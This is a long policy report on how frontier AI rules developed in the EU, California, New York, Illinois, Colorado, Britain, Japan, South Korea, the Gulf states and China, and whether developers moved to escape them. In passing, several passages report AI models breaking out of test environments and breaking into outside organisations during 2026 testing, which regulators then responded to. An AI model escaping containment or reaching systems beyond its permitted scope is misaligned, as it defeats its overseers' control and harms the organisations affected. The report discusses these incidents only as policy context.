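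OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Requests for information are the only formal steps reported so far.

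Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not meant their tests to reach real companies. If the lawyers are right, the EU can hold a developer responsible for the risks of a model it sells but perhaps not for what the same model did during testing. A developer could benefit from this gap without moving to another jurisdiction, by delaying a release or using a model only inside the company.

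The AI Office also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people as enforcement began, and Agence Europe reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the four and a half people who supervised RBS. But the Office must check technical claims by companies that know their own models much better than it does.

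The AI Office also promotes European competitiveness, which can conflict with enforcement. On 15 July, less than three weeks before its powers began, it published advice from more than 100 experts on making Europe more competitive in frontier AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The FSA's experience suggests that combining the two roles need not corrupt a regulator, but gives critics an argument against it whenever it acts firmly. For now, the critics want more enforcement. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, says enforcement is below the level he would like, and civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

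### Do developers follow EU rules everywhere?

In its summary of the AI Act, the European Commission says the law positions Europe "to play a leading role globally". This could happen through the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond the EU. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in 2022 that at least some of the Act's rules would probably have this effect.

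Their argument is strongest for models. Training a frontier model costs so much that developers usually train one and sell it everywhere. If the EU requires a developer to test that model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the developer then trains it to refuse such requests, users in Brazil and India get the safer model too. Making a separate version for them without that safety training would save the developer little money.

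Showing that the EU caused the practice is much harder. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the EU's code was finished. The experts who wrote the code drew on these documents. Safety frameworks that apply worldwide are therefore weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because most of the code's signatories had already promised to have one. The code made the promises harder to abandon, since the AI Office can now ask whether a company has kept them. That could matter a great deal for a company that would otherwise have dropped its framework, but nobody has yet observed such a case.

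Under the code, developers also send their model reports to the AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so regulators elsewhere don't automatically learn what is in them. California now requires large developers to publish their own frameworks, which makes it even harder to separate the influence of one law from another.

Companies can vary products by country more easily than models. In January 2026, governments objected to Grok's sexual images. The social network X, which xAI owns, said it had stopped users everywhere from having the Grok account edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes, but had blocked the generation of such images only in countries where they were illegal. A few lines in Meta's licence for Llama 4 similarly separate European customers from everyone else.

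Invisible marks on AI-made images and sound may be the best candidate for a Brussels effect. A picture made in Canada can reach a French reader within seconds, so marking only what Europeans generate would leave many gaps. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-made content, according to 高. OpenAI has extended its marks to audio, using a watermark that Google introduced in 2023, so this technique too existed before the EU requirement. If developers that had never marked their output start doing so worldwide after the grace period ends on 2 December 2026, that will be better evidence that the EU changed what they do elsewhere.

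## California, New York, Illinois and the attempt to override state AI laws

A developer that dislikes California's rules can move to Texas without paying tariffs or arranging visas for its staff, and can keep selling to Californians. States also compete openly for technology companies, so a race to the bottom should be easier to find among states than among countries. Since 2024, state lawmakers have dropped most of their strictest proposals, sometimes after warnings that companies would leave. But California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for frontier developers, and the strongest pressure to remove those laws has come from the federal government rather than from rival states.

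### California rejects one bill and passes another

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and more than $100 million of computing. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down completely (the "kill switch"), and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check who their customers were. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), experts thought even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

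OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener answered that it applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were, so companies could not avoid it by moving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His stated objection was that it singled out the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. In his veto message he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier that month he had told an industry conference that he wanted to keep the state's dominance. Because he made that remark before the veto, it is fairly good evidence that competition was a factor in his decision, but it does not show that he believed the threats to leave.

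Newsom then commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which recommended transparency, outside testing and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law makes large frontier developers publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check the companies' claims. It argues that the resulting information will help lawmakers write better rules later.

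SB 53's weakness is in checking whether companies comply. Lawmakers added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill also lost some of its safety and liability provisions because of industry lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its own framework. The attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Before 2008, the FSA similarly relied on bank managers' own controls, although it did not make banks publish them.

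### New York rewrites its law and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53, with outside audits, a ban on releasing dangerous models and fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes the changes in detail. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which uses the same definitions.

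| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York, as first signed | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, or trained on such a model's outputs | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | any developer of such a model | annual revenue above $500 million | spending above $5 million on one model and $100 million in total | annual revenue above $500 million | annual revenue above $500 million |
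| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days (CSIS) or 72 hours (press reports) |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | no separate deadline | 24 hours | no separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | yes | no | yes | no | yes, from January 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | yes | no | yes | no | no |
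| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training computing | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Start date | none | January 2026 | none (amended) | January 2027 | January 2027 |

New York's new maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A developer with sales of $20 billion a year takes that in about every 26 minutes, so the fine is trivial to the companies most likely to pay it. The old maximum of $30 million was about 13 hours of sales. The EU could fine a developer of similar size €600 million. State fines apply to each violation, so several could add up, and bad publicity may cost a company more than the fine does.

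New York's law differs from California's. It kept the 72-hour deadline and gave enforcement to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers must pay for the office's work, and the office can write further rules. California has given no agency a comparable power. But New York dropped the section protecting whistleblowers, which California kept.

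Hochul presented the amended act as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. The RAISE Act applies to any model that a developer trains, sells or runs in New York, so companies could not have escaped the stricter version by moving to San Francisco. Fear of losing them is therefore a poor explanation for the rewrite. It looks more like the FSA's reluctance to "gold plate" the Basel minimum, because a governor who asked for more than California's standard, which the industry could accept, had to explain why.

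Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit, which California and New York had each considered and dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as intentionally coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. Lawmakers in the three states did build on one another's texts, but a deliberate division of labour is hard to believe given that New York first considered an audit itself.

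Differences between state laws may raise standards for everyone. If a developer discovers a serious incident on 1 March, it must report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. The company will probably write one report, on New York's timetable, and send it to both. Likewise, an Illinois auditor will examine a framework that the developer uses nationwide. California's car-emission limits spread in a similar way. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, so nobody yet knows how thorough they will be.

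### Why the strictest provisions disappeared

CSIS compared six state bills with the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a model law proposed by Anthropic. It found that nearly all of them called for companies to write and publish a safety framework, assess each model's dangerous capabilities, and take measures to reduce the risks. They differed on which companies, models and harms to cover. The most demanding bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

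Lawmakers dropped several provisions along the way. No bill after SB 1047 included a kill switch or duties for companies that rent out computing power. New York removed its ban on releasing dangerous models, and lawmakers generally raised the thresholds so that the laws covered fewer companies. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, made by xAI and OpenAI. About fifteen more exceeded the EU's lower threshold. Developers seldom publish these totals, so the count depends on outside estimates, and newer models have probably increased it.

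The CSIS study attributes the convergence to the same few companies, academics and campaign groups taking part in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels, often in the same months. It also suggests that SB 53 had a lock-in effect, since other states moved quickly towards it once it had become law. This is more persuasive than the idea that each state undercut the last to attract developers, because no state offered a developer lighter rules in return for moving there, and none of the three later repealed its law. The study cannot show how much of the companies' influence came from their arguments and how much from their value to the Californian economy, because lobbyists use both at once.

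A law that requires only what companies already do makes it harder to abandon good practice but does not improve poor practice, as with Basel I. CSIS cites a rating by the research group SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. CSIS also cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. No American authority could have compelled that decision, and a company with different priorities could have released the model.

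There is a better reason than industry convenience to limit these laws to transparency, however. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws published in October by the American Enterprise Institute, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A kill switch designed in 2024 might have suited chatbots but been useless for a model that copies itself to other computers. Support from an institute that usually opposes regulation also suggests that these laws will be harder to repeal than SB 1047 would have been. But if lawmakers choose transparency because they know too little to do more, they need to act on what the companies disclose.

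### Colorado's law on high-risk uses

Colorado instead regulated uses of AI, as the EU did for its high-risk systems. Its 2024 law covered decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and required companies to take reasonable care that their systems did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly, warning that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and asking lawmakers to improve the law before it took effect.

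Colorado lawmakers first postponed the state's AI law from February to June 2026. Governor Polis then set up a working group, which unanimously supported a revised framework, according to a survey of state rules by the policy group Center Forward (2026). In April xAI sued to stop the law, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a federal magistrate judge temporarily blocked enforcement. In May lawmakers replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them and giving them a way to challenge the result.

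As in the EU, the companies that gained most from the delay were employers, lenders and software suppliers, which cannot easily stop serving local people. A Denver hospital, for example, would not leave Colorado over a notice requirement. Polis did worry about technology companies, but the wider pattern points to local business lobbying and the difficulty of defining discrimination by software. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors in other states also vetoed or derailed broad AI bills they considered too onerous, after which lawmakers returned with narrower ones.

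Some of those narrower laws have spread quickly. In 2026 six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). These rules often protect children, and a company can avoid them only by giving up customers in the state. Under those conditions, states that compete hard for business were willing to regulate.

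### Have developers left?

No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53 or its predecessor, SB 1047. Some companies have moved or discussed moving for other reasons. Elon Musk, who supported SB 1047, announced in 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, citing a California law about schools and gender identity. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's plan to become a more conventional business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The data company Palantir, which is not a frontier developer, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026 without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether Colorado's AI law played a part.

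SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and costs developers little, so the absence of departures doesn't show how they would have reacted to SB 1047. OpenAI's later behaviour is more revealing, because a company that planned to escape the state laws would not ask Congress to apply them everywhere. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, now praises the three state laws as "reverse federalism", in which states develop a common approach that Congress can adopt.

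The two-country example helps explain why the threat was weak. In the example, a strict government loses business to a lax one, but a law that applies wherever a company sells its product removes most of that loss. Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so a developer that left the three states would lose much of its income. The example also gives a reason to expect lax rules. Only about one American in nine lives in California, so if a model made there caused a disaster, most of the victims would probably live elsewhere.

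The legal reach of these laws is less certain than their market power. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state. California's has no such clause, and its courts generally presume that California laws do not apply to conduct outside the state. A 2023 US Supreme Court decision is encouraging for the states, because it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of the farms were in other states.

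Developers have also moved model training, the most mobile part of their work, for reasons unrelated to safety rules. OpenAI trains models in Texas and xAI in Tennessee, where they found land and electricity. The three state laws apply based on where a company offers its product, so a company can't avoid them by training in another state.

### Washington tries to override the states

Preemption means that a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, attributes the defeat to bad drafting and to Senate rules on budget bills, which forced the sponsors to contort the text. Senators' support for state regulation was therefore weaker than the vote suggests.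 Congress rejected a second attempt later that year.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, contends that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress, and Congress has passed no general AI law for it to cite.

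Federal pressure on states can work without a lawsuit. In February 2026 the White House told Republican leaders in Utah that it opposed a bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill failed. Two Democratic states, New York and Illinois, still completed their laws after the order.

The administration wanted to override state rules because it saw them as an obstacle to keeping the United States ahead of China. The federal government could act for the fifty states as the common regulator in Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model. But it also competes with other countries, so it may want lighter rules than the states would choose for themselves. The moratorium would have overridden the state laws without putting a federal rule in their place.

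Later federal proposals have offered more in return for overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required safety frameworks much like those in the state laws and blocked state rules on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the floor set by the states into "a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

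In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the audits and incident reports and limited the override to three functions. By September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The case for one national rule

Companies that work nationally have a reasonable complaint about fifty separate sets of rules. If every state required its own $1 million audit, the total of $50 million would be 0.25 percent of sales for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but 10 percent for one that earns $500 million. Separate rules would protect the biggest companies from smaller rivals. Rules can also contradict each other, for example if one state required a developer to publish test results that another ordered it to keep secret. Londono (2026), in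 *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that such patchworks proved costly, confusing and self-defeating for earlier digital technology. Londono would support a federal framework only if it overrode the state laws.

Other arguments for national rules do not concern cost. A model that helps somebody build a biological weapon endangers people in every state, and the federal government has the classified intelligence needed to judge that danger. It already tests some models by agreement with their developers. California's rules may also determine which models people in Ohio can use, though Ohioans cannot vote for California's legislators. For similar reasons, OpenAI asks Congress to apply the states' shared requirements nationally.

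So far the patchwork is smaller than its critics suggest. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, counted more than 1,500 AI bills before state legislatures this year, but most bills fail and only three states have frontier AI laws. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a study for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) disputes the administration's claim that states are regulating AI in fifty different ways. All three frontier laws also let a developer meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). American and European regulators used the same approach for derivatives, and it would spare companies some duplicate work while keeping the state laws in place.

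*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up lobby group Engine, argues that a template agreed between large states and large developers may suit both while burdening the small companies that build on the developers' models. A national law based on the same template would have the same fault. Whether one national law is better than three state laws therefore depends mostly on what the national law requires and whether Congress can update it. Congress has so far passed nothing comparable to the state laws, so a state that gave up its law in exchange for a weak federal one might wait years for a better one.

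### Stricter proposals return

AI models broke out during testing in 2026, which changed the politics. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting plan was published on 18 November. Under it, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training and release. The state could also shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and would limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026).

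CSIS had concluded months earlier that the kill switch had lost support. That was accurate for laws passed up to June, but there had been no serious public scare in that period. Bank regulators changed their minds in much the same way after 2008. The plan is not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, and Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

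Congress has moved in the same direction. By early December members had put forward three major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put federal evaluators inside AI companies. None has become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could produce a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto any bill passed without Republican support. Outside Congress, Fiefia, the Utah legislator, debated preemption with an industry representative and EPIC's director on 2 December, as Keith (2026) describes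 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

California's limit on self-improvement would test developers' threat to leave more severely than any state law so far. A developer that moves out of California must still follow the state's rules on selling models if it keeps its customers there. But a rule about research inside the company may apply only where the research takes place, and a developer could move a few hundred researchers to Texas much more easily than it could give up its Californian customers.

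## Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and China: how strict to be

A developer that moves from California to Texas stays in the same national market. Moving abroad is harder, but national governments have more to offer than states do, including visas, public money and electricity. Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and China have made very different choices about AI rules. The table shows their positions in January 2026, when South Korea's law took effect.

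| | Rules written for AI | Duties for the most capable models | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | no general AI law | none | none |
| Japan | a 2025 law to promote AI | a general duty to cooperate with the government | none |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | managing risks above 10^26 operations | up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but no fines for at least a year |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | strategies and voluntary principles | none | none |
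| China | registration, security assessment and labelling | the same as for any public AI service | suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### Britain's postponed bill

In 2021 Oliver Dowden, Britain's technology secretary, wrote that leaving the EU gave the country a fresh chance to set the global path for digital regulation, and that this path would be "pro-innovation". The next year the government told existing regulators to supervise the use of AI with a light touch, and left the development of models alone (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Dowden wrote before that decision, so his words are good evidence that ministers saw lighter rules as a way to compete. After ChatGPT appeared, the government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' consent.

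The Labour Party went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won, ministers pulled the bill from the King's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, at the last minute and without explanation, according to Nover in *From Sunak to Starmer*. Only a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" remained (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

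Accounts differ on why the bill was delayed further. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cites anonymous Labour sources who told the *Guardian* in early 2025 that ministers were holding it back to please the Trump administration. Queen Mary University of London's commentary *The UK in the AI regulation debate* links the delay to British hopes of avoiding American tariffs. In public, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he wanted a wider bill that would also cover copyright, which Tech Monitor reported would take at least another year. His successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed in December 2025 that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one.

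American pressure probably mattered in 2025, but it can't explain why ministers dropped the bill in July 2024, four months before Trump won the election. British artists and AI companies were also fighting over copyright, which gave ministers a domestic reason to wait. The bill might not have changed much anyway. In October 2025, a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the government meant it to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

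By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was arguing that Britain didn't need the bill. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he gave two reasons. Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating English law. Developers that train on unlicensed work risk being sued by the owners, but that is not a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't address people in Britain who depend on models that foreign companies train abroad. The EU's law covers models trained abroad.

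Britain would find it harder to copy the EU, because it produces only about 3 percent of the world's output. A developer with sales of $20 billion would have $600 million at stake in Britain if it made 3 percent of its sales there, compared with $4 billion in the EU if it made a fifth of its sales there.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a September 2026 report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, nonetheless called for a dedicated bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The committee objected that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. But its main concerns were discrimination and privacy, and a law along those lines might do little about catastrophic risk. In its November reply, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

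On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, warned MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). When MPs asked about a bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. He hopes the G20 will agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. If the government waits for that summit, a bill could hardly take effect before 2028, four years after the manifesto.

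There is a good argument for seeking global agreement before Britain legislates, because if every country adopts the same rules, none loses business by being strict. Technology companies told the human rights committee that they would welcome more harmonised global standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. But Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, hours before Burnham asked the same meeting for global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If Britain won't legislate until others agree, the least willing government can delay British law.

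Ministers are meanwhile regulating some AI through a cybersecurity bill. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that, after models broke into outside organisations during tests, Narayan promised amendments on "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would, after very little debate, let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could come under these powers because an energy company uses its model. If Smith is right, Britain may get binding powers over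 frontier developers without passing the promised bill, and the break-ins will have done more to bring this about than two years of manifesto commitments.

Britain's light rules did not secure Stargate UK, a data centre project that OpenAI announced in September 2025 and had shelved by the following April, according to a column in The National (2026). British newspapers reported that the company cited energy costs and regulation. Britain had no safety law for AI models at the time, so the complaint about regulation probably concerned something else, such as copyright.

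### Japan and South Korea

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, and the government says it wants Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world. Under the law, companies must try to use AI and to cooperate with government policy, but the government can't fine those that don't. When AI violates people's rights, officials can investigate and advise the company responsible. Ministers argued that existing laws covered many harms and that Japan's bigger problem was falling behind. In a government survey published in 2024, 9 percent of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 46 percent of Americans and 56 percent of Chinese.

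Japan is competing for AI developers, but it had no strict AI law to loosen and chose not to write one. Developers gain more from an earlier concession, a 2018 change to copyright law that lets them copy most published works for training without permission.

South Korea passed a stricter law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and manage the risks of systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. California uses the same threshold, and none of the models CSIS counted above it was Korean. Large foreign companies must also appoint a local representative.

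The maximum fine is about $20,000, which a developer with sales of $20 billion a year takes in about every half a minute. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to prepare. In late 2025, Startup Alliance, a Korean support group for new companies, surveyed 101 AI start-ups and found that only 2 percent had a plan for complying. The government says it wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and both the small fines and the grace period fit that aim. As in the EU, though, the companies that most needed the delay were local ones that could not move elsewhere.

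American developers have expanded in both Japan and South Korea. OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in April 2024, a year before Japan passed its law, and one in Seoul in September 2025, nine months after South Korea passed its stricter one. Anthropic opened its Tokyo office in October 2025 and announced a Seoul office the same month. Both companies gave commercial reasons. OpenAI, for example, said that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. The Korean law evidently did not deter them, but it requires so little of them that their expansion is weak evidence of how they would respond to stricter rules.

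### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia compete for AI business by offering energy and money. Both want income that doesn't depend on oil, and they can build power stations and data centres quickly because the state controls the land and much of the capital. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw a gigawatt of power. That November xAI announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-owned AI company. Like Stargate UK, these were plans and might not be built as announced.

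Neither country's main attraction for developers has been an escape from safety rules, but a Saudi proposal could become one. In April 2025 the country's technology regulator published a draft law on "data embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in Saudi Arabia under the law of their own country. An American company in such a centre would not benefit from lighter Saudi rules, but it would also avoid any stricter ones introduced later.

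So far the Gulf states have had to accept stricter conditions to enter the AI business, because the best chips come from American companies and need American export licences. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025 the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each to G42 and Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions are meant to keep chips and models away from China, and they do not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities. But they show that Washington could attach such a requirement to a licence.

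### China: strict about speech, looser about catastrophe

China has some of the strictest AI rules in the world and is still a leading developer. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of public AI services that could shape opinion and register them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) lists other duties. Developers must obtain their training data legally, get consent before training on personal information, and clearly label AI-generated content. Companion chatbots must make users take breaks and may not have intimate virtual relationships with minors. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

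A 2024 technical standard for the security assessment requires the developer to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, pick 1,000 of them and show that at least 900 of the answers are acceptable. The developer also needs 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another 500 questions, which are harmless. Without this last test, a developer could pass by training a model to refuse almost everything.

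The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and the theft of business secrets. None specifically covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A 2023 draft of the standard told developers to pay attention to dangers such as self-replication, but it set no test for them. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, does cover loss of control and weapons, but companies don't have to follow it. The Eco-Business opinion article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China already has the rules Americans are asking for, which is true of content and personal data but much less so of catastrophic risk.

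The two-country example offers an explanation. Political unrest in China would hurt the Chinese government itself, so it has good reason to be strict about speech whatever other countries do. An engineered pandemic would kill people everywhere, and a government that counts only its own losses will do too little to prevent it. Chinese companies also lose few customers at home because of the rules, since foreign rivals that want to serve the Chinese public must register too, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there.

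Chinese officials have also loosened proposed rules that might have slowed development. Their April 2023 draft covered research and required training data to be true and accurate. The final version, three months later, exempted AI that companies do not offer to the Chinese public and asked developers only to take effective steps to improve their data. A Chinese company can therefore train and test a dangerous model, or sell it only abroad, without registering it. Officials made these changes as the economy was slowing and Chinese models trailed American ones, which suggests that competition mattered.

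China has spent the past year closing the gap with the United States and betting on open-source models, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Chinese developers complain more about chips than about registration. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the American ban on shipping advanced chips was. One well-known company, the AI agent maker Manus, did move its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 after raising money from American investors, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The move made it easier to get American capital and models. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so its move is weak evidence about what frontier developers would do.

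### Where developers launch, hire and train

There is systematic evidence on only one of these decisions, product launches. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traced 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11 percent were released late or not at all in the EU, and 7 percent in Britain. The study tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's duties for models had applied for only ten months and the EU could not yet enforce them.

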